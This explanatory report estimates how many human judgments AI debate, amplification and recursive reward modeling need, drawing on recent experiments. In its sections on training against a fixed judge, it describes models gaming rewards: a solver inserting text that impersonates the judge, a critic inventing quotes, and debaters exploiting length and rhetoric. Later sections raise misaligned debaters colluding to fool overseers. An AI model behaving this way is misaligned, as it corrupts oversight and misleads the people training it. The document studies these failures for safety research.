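After training, the debaters won 67% of their debates against other versions of the model, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, even though it had never trained on these debaters' transcripts. Training consultants to be more persuasive didn't make the judge more accurate.

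The debaters don't seem to have won by exploiting quirks of this judge. Their win rates with it had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51.

Letting debaters answer each other's arguments made little difference to the judge's accuracy. Over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both sides by consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing a case for each answer.

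The team used 1,611 human judgments, but a judge of debates may need more or fewer. The more recent experiments don't help to estimate the number, because their developers prompted their judges instead of training them. A judge for the report on quantitative easing might need more examples, since its debates would cover many more kinds of disagreement than debates over questions about short stories.

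### Judges that have seen no human verdicts

A judge trained on human verdicts predicts what people would decide, including some of their mistakes. A prompted judge follows written instructions and otherwise relies on its general training.

Both judges should reach the same answer to a math problem. But if the question is how much construction disruption is acceptable for a better transit system, a prompted judge reflects people's views only as far as its general training and instructions convey them.

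*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested prompted judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, then acted as critic and agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions that the proposer defended without a critic.

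They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything can't score above 50%.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Share the judge can solve alone | Gain from debate, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 |
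| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 |

The last two results for programming could easily be due to chance. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the first pair to 7.3 points, mostly by improving the judge's performance without a critic.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges better at rejecting wrong solutions. Their approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their error rate on correct ones stayed about the same. This is useful in training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

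The threshold that Elasky and colleagues propose requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge to check the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. It doesn't require a minimum ability to solve the task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and still gained 14 points from debate.

Neither condition held for the two pairs that gained nothing. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The judges also did less checking themselves when they had a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16–31% with one.

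With only five pairs, the experiment can't show which condition matters more, or whether both simply reflect more capable models.

In the three successful pairs, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's, which explains why rebuttals didn't help. The first critique already contained the useful information, so a judge that had checked it rarely had reason to change its verdict. Verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time. In the other two pairs, the critic couldn't improve the judge's verdicts, even with further rounds.

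These critics could agree with a solution and weren't trained to win, so the results don't show whether a judge can rely in the same way on a critic that earns a reward for every rejection.

### Why people gained more than models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

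Among about 90 people, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single consultant instead.

Five proprietary models started at 85–93% and ended at 79–96%. Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. All three small open-weight models got worse, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

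People gained more from the debates, but all five proprietary models were still right more often, so replacing people with one of those models would have made the verdicts on these questions more accurate. Carro and colleagues think the models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, which left little for a debate to add. The models would lose that advantage on a question whose answer nobody has published.

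The researchers also told some model judges to hold a false belief about the topic, to see whether debate would correct it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in this condition rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following instructions rather than failing to recognize a good argument.

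The three studies gave judges different kinds of help:

| Study | Judge | What a debate could add | Effect on the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arnesen and colleagues | One model trained on human verdicts | Quotes from a story the judge couldn't read | 4 points more accurate as the debaters improved |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five prompted models | A better model's check of a solution the judge could see | Gains of 14–16 points for three judges, almost none for two |
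| Carro and colleagues | People | Facts that few of them knew | 16 points more accurate |
| Carro and colleagues | Eight prompted models | Facts that the larger models mostly knew | Mixed |

One possible explanation for these results is that a debate helps when it gives the judge information the judge lacks and can use. Human judges lacked the facts but could follow the arguments. The large models mostly had the facts already, and the small ones may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

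The rules for the debaters differed too. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution, and its agreement was evidence that the solution was correct. In Carro and colleagues' debates, an equally capable model always defended the false statement.

For the report on quantitative easing, a model judge might already be able to recall the main published studies, so a debate about their findings would add little. But it couldn't judge whether table 7 reports those findings correctly until a debater pointed to the relevant numbers.

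### When the debaters train against a fixed judge

A judge that labels finished answers well may still fail in training, where the debaters can try thousands of ways to persuade it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style math problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of "correct" votes, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

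Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to add text impersonating the judge or the critic to its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Having the judge vote eight times evens out random errors, but a trick that reliably fools the judge can still work in all eight votes.

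With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task with no known answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

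The critic exploited the judge as well. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long texts. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic often criticized trivial ambiguities in a problem's wording. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them.

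Instructions to behave honestly didn't help, because the reward overrode them. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway. The same effect could also be useful, since a solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

The team also used the known answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned slowly, although the same model could learn to recognize correct solutions accurately. As in the study by Elasky and colleagues, a good critic isn't enough if the judge doesn't use its points.

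### Why a rebuttal can help in training

Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting the solver rebut the critique when they used the normal judge. Rebuttals did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The solver then became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

This is consistent with the finding that rebuttals added nothing when models only labeled solutions. The critics in that study were not rewarded for rejecting solutions, and they mostly erred by approving wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues' critic, by contrast, learned to invent quotes and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. A rebuttal let the solver answer these fabrications, which a weak judge would otherwise tend to believe.

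Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found a similar effect without training any models. It had a model write many solutions to each problem and calculated what would happen if the judge's favorite of up to 20 were chosen. On ten programming problems, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal math proofs, however, the rebuttal lowered accuracy.

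Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also found this kind of exploitation when selecting among answers in programming and competition math. Zhou notes that a judge can overestimate a model's accuracy by at most 1 minus that accuracy, or 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. The overestimate can be much larger on difficult tasks, where developers most need a judge's help.

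The two groups disagree about whether the critic also needs training. Arcadia Alignment selected a critic's most persuasive critiques and found no clear difference from an ordinary critic, but its main analysis used only 28 problems and might have missed a small effect. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic.

In the experiment, debates with rebuttals produced 50,000 transcripts to score per problem. For each problem, the model judge cost about $3 to run, while generating the debates cost about $500. Developers want a model to judge because people, at three minutes per transcript, would need 2,500 hours to judge the debates about one problem.

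### What people still have to judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect models to judge debates and people to design the rules, audit the results and improve the method. They consider quick human verdicts hopelessly impractical when a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. They also suspect that, with enough training, a model will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something such as a critic counteracts this.

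Another problem for a judge trained on human verdicts is that the debates change. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was trained on consultancies by people and GPT-4 Turbo. When it first judged the team's own consultant, it sided with the consultant only 36% of the time, although the consultant was defending the correct answer half the time. The team suspected that this consultant was either less skilled than the earlier ones or too different from them.

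As training continues, the debates become less like the ones people judged. A developer can collect new verdicts and retrain the judge, much as the human predictor in amplification needs new transcripts. Starting with 1,611 human judgments and adding 500 at each of ten points in training would raise M to 6,611. M depends on how quickly the debates change, not directly on how many there are.

A prompted judge doesn't need these verdicts, but developers still have to check its work. Suppose it agrees with people about 90% of the time. To measure that rate to within 3 percentage points, people would have to judge a random sample of about 384 debates. The sample size is nearly the same for 10,000 debates as for 10 million, so A doesn't have to grow with N. A does grow with the number of audits, and ten audits over the course of training would take about 3,840 human verdicts.

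Finding a rare trick takes more work. If it appears in 1% of debates, people need to read 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If it appears in 0.1%, they need to read almost 3,000. But a successful trick can spread quickly, as the impersonations did, so regular small audits may be more useful than one large audit at the end.

All of this assumes that people recognize the trick. An argument that fools the judge may also fool the auditor, and then the two will agree. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debaters that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Neither would point out the other's mistakes, and a person reading the transcript might find nothing wrong.

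Developers can check the judge by including some questions with known answers, which need no new human judgments. Kenton and colleagues noticed the falling accuracy because they had such answers for every problem. But a judge that does well on math may still fail on economics. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking the judge against a stronger model that isn't used in training. This saves human time only if developers already have good reason to trust the stronger model.

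The most reliable check is for an expert to evaluate the work without relying on the debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic is better than the judge at the kind of task in question before using debate. For reports like the one on quantitative easing, experts would first have to evaluate a set of reports in full, which would take several days per report. Even if experts evaluated 30 reports and the judge had been right about all of them, its true error rate could still be almost 10%.

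## How long does one human judgment take, and how many people must give it?

One verdict can take anywhere from a few minutes to most of an hour. The half hour assumed earlier was for a ten-page transcript of about 5,000 words. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives 200 to 400 words a minute as the typical silent reading speed, so reading ten pages would take 13 to 25 minutes. Researchers have mostly tested human judges on much shorter debates, and the judges still made many mistakes.

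### What judges did in four studies

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. They debated questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. After each round, the judge could ask questions, then chose whether to stop or continue. A judge who continued lost a small part of the score.

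The judges were right in 84% of these debates, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average. When a debater argued unopposed, the judges were right 74% of the time and took four rounds. Sessions in the study averaged about 1,000 words, which would take an estimated 2.5 to 5 minutes to read, not counting the time the judge spent writing questions.

Some judges should have taken longer. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or right after changing their minds, before the other side could reply. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, they had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater.

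In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), human judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with two copies of GPT-4o arguing for three rounds. Each task took about 11 minutes, including writing comments after every round and a reason for the verdict. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it.

Carro and colleagues used debates of at most 600 words, which take an estimated 1.5 to 3 minutes to read. Liu and colleagues used debates of roughly 610 to 830 words. They expected a whole session to take 15 minutes, but this included instructions, a practice debate and questionnaires, which a regular judge would not have to repeat for every verdict.

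| Study | What the judge read | Minutes per verdict | Accuracy after the debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | About 1,000 words, 2.7 rounds | 2.5–5 (estimate, reading only) | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds | 11 (whole task) | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Up to 600 words, three rounds | 1.5–3 (estimate, reading only) | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | About 610–830 words, three rounds | 1.5–4 (estimate, reading only) | 52% |

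Practice may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Judges in the 2023 study took part repeatedly and learned the right answer after every debate, while those in the two 2026 studies judged one debate each. But the questions and debaters also differed, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from practice.

Practice probably also saves time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of a different kind of checking, mentions that court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case. It allowed its inexperienced participants ten minutes, based on the average in a pilot study.

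Finding suitable judges takes time too. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people to find 68 with the beliefs they wanted to study. If each person took the median time of 9.5 minutes, the survey took about 103 hours in total, compared with 164 hours for the 896 sessions that followed. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people but kept only 507 responses, partly because some people failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

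Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of accuracy. Carro and colleagues paid an average of £16.93 an hour for judging debates, and Liu and colleagues paid $18 an hour plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. These modest rates are for people without special expertise. An economist would cost more and might need to open the cited studies, which the judges in these experiments didn't do.

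### How rhetoric changes a verdict

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater can gain votes through style alone. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges saw only the debate, in which each side gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal.

The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases. The rewritten side kept returning to the facts it had presented first, used more words than necessary, relied on a logical fallacy or used technical jargon. Half of the rewritten debates changed the arguments of the side accusing the culprit, and half changed those of the other side. In total, 369 people judged 68 debates, including two versions of each rewritten debate and four unaltered debates.

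On average, the rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 67% of debates when its own arguments were rewritten and 50% when its opponent's were. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra words, but none was statistically significant on its own.

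The researchers screened the debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each rewritten debate, and it passed only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. Otherwise, the researchers regenerated it. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and unscreened manipulations would probably have less effect.

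The screened result may be more relevant to debate training, though, because a debater that trains against a learned judge also keeps the techniques that change that judge's verdict. The experiment suggests that some of these techniques would work on the people who audit the judge too. It doesn't show that debaters would discover them in training, because the researchers told the models which techniques to use.

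Only 30% of judges correctly identified the rewritten side. These judges chose that side less often than other judges did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. About half of the judges who saw an unaltered debate also reported noticing bias, so asking people whether a debate seems manipulated would be a poor test.

Speaking order may matter even more than style. Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had the same speaking order in all its versions, and there were only two stories for each order, so some of the difference could come from the stories themselves.

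### How many votes make a reliable verdict?

If judges make independent mistakes, a developer can ask several of them about the same debate and use the majority verdict. For a majority that is right 95% of the time, the number needed is roughly

**votes = 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²**

where p is the chance that one judge is right. The formula is slightly too low for very accurate judges, so the table uses exact values for them. The times assume 11 minutes per verdict.

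| Accuracy of one judge | Votes needed | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | About 270 | 50 hours |
| 60% | About 65 | 12 hours |
| 70% | About 15 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 80% | 7 | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 90% | 3 | 33 minutes |

Making judges more accurate can therefore save far more time than shortening the debate. If a longer debate raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, each verdict could take four times as long and the majority vote would still take less human time in total.

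If rhetoric lowered accuracy from 60% by the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues measured, to 51.4%, the developer would need about 3,400 votes instead of 65.

After their experiments, Carro and colleagues tested voting on real verdicts by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 62.5% of the groups, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. About 59% of all the judges in those experiments were right individually. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is close to the unweighted result.

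The majority's accuracy differed widely from this average depending on what the judges believed before the debate. The researchers had first asked each judge about the general topic, for instance whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The majority verdict was right 83% of the time when most of a group started with the true belief, but only 42% of the time when most started with the false one. The debates had helped these latter groups too, since only 19% of them would have been right beforehand, but voting couldn't remove a mistake that most members shared.

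More votes would make this worse. Among people who started with the false belief and judged a debate alone, 44% were right. A majority vote of 65 such people would be right only about 18% of the time. Choosing judges with different backgrounds can help, but a developer who doesn't know the answer may not know which belief to balance.

Discussion didn't help either. Carro and colleagues had some judges talk in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. The judges' accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

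Another way to save votes is to use only confident verdicts. In the same research, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts in that analysis. Only 28% were that confident, so a developer would have to collect between three and four verdicts, on average, for each one kept. But in the detective debates, judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. A developer would need questions with known answers to find out whether confidence predicts accuracy in a particular kind of debate.

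### Why training may need only one vote per debate

A majority vote of 65 judges is useful when a particular verdict has to be right, for example when people check a learned judge. But in training, a model learns from the average of many rewards, so wrong rewards partly cancel out if the judges' mistakes are random. The developer can then compensate for the noise by running more debates instead of adding judges to each debate.

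Suppose people can give 650 votes, each with a 60% chance of being right. With 65 votes per debate, the developer gets ten fairly reliable rewards. With one vote per debate, the developer gets 650 rewards, about 390 right and 260 wrong. The honest side still wins about 130 more debates than it loses, and chance would typically change this margin by only about 25. The debaters also practice on 650 debates instead of ten.

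For random mistakes that are equally likely in both directions, a rough estimate of the cost is

**debates needed compared with a perfect judge = 1 / (2p − 1)²**

When a judge is right 60% of the time, the average reward is one-fifth of what a perfect judge would give, but the random variation is about the same, so training needs 25 times as many debates. It needs about six times as many at 70% accuracy and about twice as many at 84%. In the cost formula, N rises while J stays at 1. At 60% accuracy, judging 25 debates once each takes less than five hours, while collecting 65 votes on one debate takes 12 hours.

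Having one person judge each debate works best when debates are cheap to generate. In the Google DeepMind experiments on math problems, generating a debate cost about one cent. An 11-minute human verdict at $18 an hour costs $3.30, so another vote costs almost the same on a new debate as on an existing one. If an AI system has to work for days to produce each report, asking several people to judge the same report becomes more cost-effective.

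More debates don't cancel out a shared bias. If jargon wins an extra 8.6% of debates, the reward for using it is small but consistent, and training can reinforce it just as it reinforces honesty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar point about AI-written research. Training on human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that people are least likely to notice, and reviewers who share a bias will miss the same ones.

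### When experts disagree about the last step

In every debate so far, the researchers knew the correct answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that experts will disagree about some subtasks, and objects that debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all assume that one person can judge each subtask correctly.

In its example, researchers want to know whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One piece of evidence is an experiment on a different model that they deliberately trained to misbehave, and someone has to judge how relevant that experiment is to the new system. Experts can disagree about this even if the experiment is flawless and nobody disputes its results, and a wrong judgment could invalidate the whole safety assessment.

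The report on quantitative easing raises similar questions. A debate might narrow to whether a study of Japan's bond purchases is useful evidence about purchases in the United States. If 60% of economists would say yes, a single verdict depends largely on which economist the developer asks.

The developer's response should depend on why people disagree. If the aim is to reflect what qualified people think, the right answer is the share who say yes. The developer can estimate that share by polling them, and the number of judgments needed grows with K², as in the doubly-efficient protocol. Whatever combines the answers must then accept percentages instead of single clear answers.

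If the question has a true answer that experts don't know, a poll measures only their opinion. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether. Polling more of them would have shown more precisely how many believed this, but wouldn't have shown whether the aether existed. Physicists abandoned the idea after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

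The paper suggests choosing and training judges carefully and giving them better tools and structured group methods, but says this probably won't be enough for the hardest questions. According to the paper, splitting up a task is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole. Whether this is true of subtasks in safety research is an open question. For the economist, judging the relevance of one Japanese study is surely easier than judging 100 pages, but it could still take an afternoon and require a second opinion.

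### When people carry out a check wrongly

A person can also make a mistake on a question with a clear answer, for example by reading the wrong row of a table. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes such mistakes in its calculations. In the paper's method, a person tests one AI system's claim through a series of small checks, rejecting the claim as soon as a check fails and accepting it once enough have passed.

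Two numbers determine how much a passed check is worth. One is c, the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. The other is q, the highest probability that a false claim would pass even a correct check. The chance that a false claim passes the check in practice is then at most

**1 − c(1 − q)**

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this number. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person keeps checking until the evidence reaches 20. The risk stays below 5% whatever the AI system says, even if the person chooses each check after seeing the results of earlier ones.

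Suppose at least one in five citations in an unsound report is wrong, while a sound report has no wrong citations. The economist checks citations at random, so q is 0.8. If the economist never makes a mistake, 14 passed checks are enough. If the economist does each check correctly 90% of the time, it takes 16, which adds only six minutes at three minutes per check.

Mistakes affect honest reports much more. A single check wrongly marked as failed is enough to reject a sound report, and at 90% reliability the chance of making no mistakes in 16 checks is only 0.9^16, or about 19%. Zhang and colleagues can't guarantee a higher chance of acceptance, though the true chance may be higher because a careless check can still give the right result. At 99% reliability, 14 checks are enough and the guaranteed chance rises to 87%. People therefore have to be very reliable on each check if they have to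 make many.

This is a reason to split checks into smaller pieces, but only if the pieces are much easier. In one of the paper's examples, which uses assumed difficulties, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet the required error limits, while doing the whole multiplication by hand with the same total effort does not.

If the opponent in a debate always finds the flaw, a false claim never passes a correct check, so q is 0 and the formula gives a remaining risk of 1 − c. With a judge who is right 90% of the time about the disputed step, one judgment leaves a 10% risk of accepting a false claim. Getting below 5% takes two judgments, and a sound claim then has at least an 81% chance of passing both. One judgment meets the 5% limit only if the judge is at least 95% reliable on that step.

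The second judgment helps only if it is reliable even when the first was wrong. Zhang and colleagues require c to hold whatever happened earlier, including mistakes that nobody noticed. Two economists who learned the same mistaken interpretation of a statistical test don't meet this condition. Each application needs its own value of c, and the paper's simulations can't provide one for human judges because a second language model did the checking.

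## How many expert-hours would one training run take under each scheme?

In this example, a developer is training a model to write reports like the one on quantitative easing, and economists supply the human judgments. Every value in this table is an assumption. The last column gives the closest measurement, if there is one.

| Input | Assumed value | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training signals | 100,000 | Guess |
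| Minutes per verdict | 15 | Non-experts took about 11 minutes per task for short debates about COVID-19 |
| Minutes per human call | 5 | Guess |
| Branching factor and depth | 10 and 3 | Guess about how an economist would split up the report |
| Verdicts to train a learned judge | 10,000 | Arnesen and colleagues used 1,611 |
| Calls to train a human predictor | 20,000 | Christiano and colleagues needed 6,000 to 24,000 per toy task, from a program |
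| Reward modeling labels per level | 10,000 | Guess; Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 in total |
| Minutes per label | 5 | One comparison of two passage summaries took 4 minutes |
| Later human checks | 1,000 | Enough to measure 90% agreement to within 2 percentage points |

None of the measured times comes from experts judging long reports.

The next table applies the cost formulas to these inputs. A person-year is 2,000 hours.

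| Scheme | Human judgments | Expert-hours | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, a person judges every one | 100,000 | 25,000 | 12.5 |
| Amplification, a person makes all 11 calls per signal | 1.1 million | 91,700 | 46 |
| Amplification, a person at all 1,111 questions | 111 million | 9.26 million | 4,630 |
| Debate with a learned judge | 11,000 | 2,750 | 1.4 |
| Amplification with a human predictor | 21,000 | 1,750 | 0.9 |
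| Recursive reward modeling, four levels | 41,000 | 3,420 | 1.7 |

Amplification takes 370 times as many expert-hours as debate if people handle every question, and 3.7 times as many if they split questions only one level deep, as in the published method.

The figure of 9.26 million hours is based on one human call per question. If posing a question is a separate call, there are 2,221 calls per tree and the total doubles to 18.5 million hours. The figure for one level is a little too high, because a question about a single source takes one call instead of 11. If the developer divided the signals evenly among reports, chapters, claims and sources, that figure would fall to about 70,800 hours.

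The recursive reward modeling row is based on one agent for each of those four kinds of task, so the developer collects 40,000 labels and 1,000 checks. With 100,000 labels, as in the book project, recursive reward modeling would take about 8,400 hours.

### When is debate cheaper?

If people judge every signal, and both schemes need the same number of signals, debate and amplification cost the same when

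**minutes per verdict = (k + 1) × minutes per human call**

where k is the number of subquestions. With ten subquestions and five-minute calls, debate is cheaper as long as a verdict takes less than 55 minutes. With two subquestions, the limit is 15 minutes, which is exactly the assumed verdict time, so the two schemes would tie. Much of debate's advantage in the table therefore comes from the assumption that the economist asks ten subquestions at a time.

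The schemes may not need the same number of signals. Debate loses its advantage if it needs more than 3.7 times as many as amplification. By the earlier rough estimate for random mistakes, this happens when judges are right less than about 76% of the time and amplification's targets are perfect. Amplification can also get more from each signal. Christiano and colleagues trained their model about ten times on each target answer before discarding it.

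With a learned judge and a human predictor, the costs are equal when

**(M + A) × minutes per verdict = (M + A) × minutes per human call**

with debate's M and A on the left and amplification's on the right. Because the number of subquestions no longer matters, the order reverses, with amplification taking 1,750 hours and debate 2,750. A verdict takes three times as long as a call, so amplification is cheaper unless its predictor needs more than three times as many human judgments as the judge does.

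This reversal depends on two guesses. If 1,611 verdicts were enough to train the judge, debate would take about 650 hours, again fewer than amplification. Debate would also take fewer hours if each verdict took less than about nine and a half minutes. Amplification's total could rise, however, because checking the predictor might require people to work through whole transcripts. A thousand transcripts with 11 calls each would bring that total to about 2,580 hours, almost as much as debate's. A developer could settle the question by training both stand-ins on a few thousand judgments each and comparing how quickly they improve.

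### Changing one input at a time

The table gives expert-hours when one input changes and the others stay the same. An empty cell means that the total doesn't change.

| Change | Debate, people judge | Amplification, 11 calls | Amplification, every question | Learned judge | Human predictor | Recursive reward modeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25,000 | 91,700 | 9.26 million | 2,750 | 1,750 | 3,420 |
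| Depth 2 | | | 925,000 | | | 2,580 |
| Depth 5 | | | 926 million | | | 5,080 |
| 5-minute verdicts | 8,330 | | | 920 | | |
| 60-minute verdicts | 100,000 | | | 11,000 | | |
| Three judges per debate | 75,000 | | | 8,250 | | |
| Stand-ins retrained ten times | | | | 30,250 | 19,250 | 37,600 |

The formulas for the four schemes with empty cells in those rows don't include depth, but in practice depth would probably affect those schemes too. A deeper tree makes debates longer, which adds to the minutes per verdict, and a human predictor may need examples of more kinds of questions.

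Verdict time affects debate's total more than anything else in the table. Amplification with 11 calls takes 55 minutes. Debate takes longer than that at 60 minutes per verdict, but less with three judges at 15 minutes each, which adds up to 45 minutes.

The last row assumes that the developer starts over each time, with a completely new set of judgments and checks. The learned judge then needs 121,000 human verdicts, which is more than the 100,000 it was supposed to replace. A stand-in saves time only if

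**M + A < N × J**

Adding 1,000 new verdicts at each of the ten retrainings, instead of replacing all 10,000, would reduce the total to 5,250 hours. With a million signals, even replacing all 10,000 each time would take less time than having people judge every debate, which would require 250,000 hours.

### How many signals does a run need?

By current standards, 100,000 signals is a small number. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, generates 4,096 to 8,192 responses at each step of reinforcement learning, so 100,000 signals would last 12 to 24 steps. A run of 1,000 steps would need four to eight million signals. If a person had to judge a debate for each signal, the judging would take one to two million hours. The learned judge would still need only 2,750 hours of human time, provided it didn't need retraining.

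Developers get millions of signals from a modest amount of expert work by reusing it. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), a 357-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 tasks for which experts had written scoring rubrics. The model tried each task 16 times, so one pass through the tasks gave 16,000 signals, and about six passes would give 100,000. If each rubric took four hours to write, the experts would spend 4,000 hours in total, or 2.4 minutes for each of the 100,000 signals.

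Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that each task is used five times, with 64 attempts each time, which gives 320 signals per task. At that rate, 100,000 signals would take about 310 tasks. Erdil and his coauthors sell training tasks and argue that developers should spend more on each one, but they took the number of attempts from the training of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

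They also estimate that one attempt at a difficult task would soon use 500,000 tokens and cost $7.50, compared with about a cent for each debate in the Google DeepMind experiments. Each signal also carries little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that an attempt at a task near the limit of a model's abilities uses more than a million output tokens, and that a success-or-failure result gives less than one bit of information. A verdict on who won a debate also gives at most one bit.

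In a common training method, the model learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if they all get the same score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training tasks. Several wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the success rate is 2%, there is a 27% chance that 64 attempts all fail. At 15 minutes per attempt, a person would then have spent 16 hours on judgments from which the model learns nothing.

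### What theory says about the number of debates

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat debate training as a game that two players repeat many times, choosing each time from a huge set of possible arguments. They measure a player's *regret*, which is how many more points the player would have won by using the single best argument every time. If each debate is worth between 0 and 1 point, their result implies that, apart from a constant factor,

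**rounds needed = ln(number of possible arguments) / ε²**

where ε is the average regret per round. If an argument is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, there are 2^1000 possible arguments, and the logarithm is about 693. Reducing the average regret to 0.1 then takes about 69,000 rounds, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 277,000. Doubling the length of the arguments only doubles the number of rounds.

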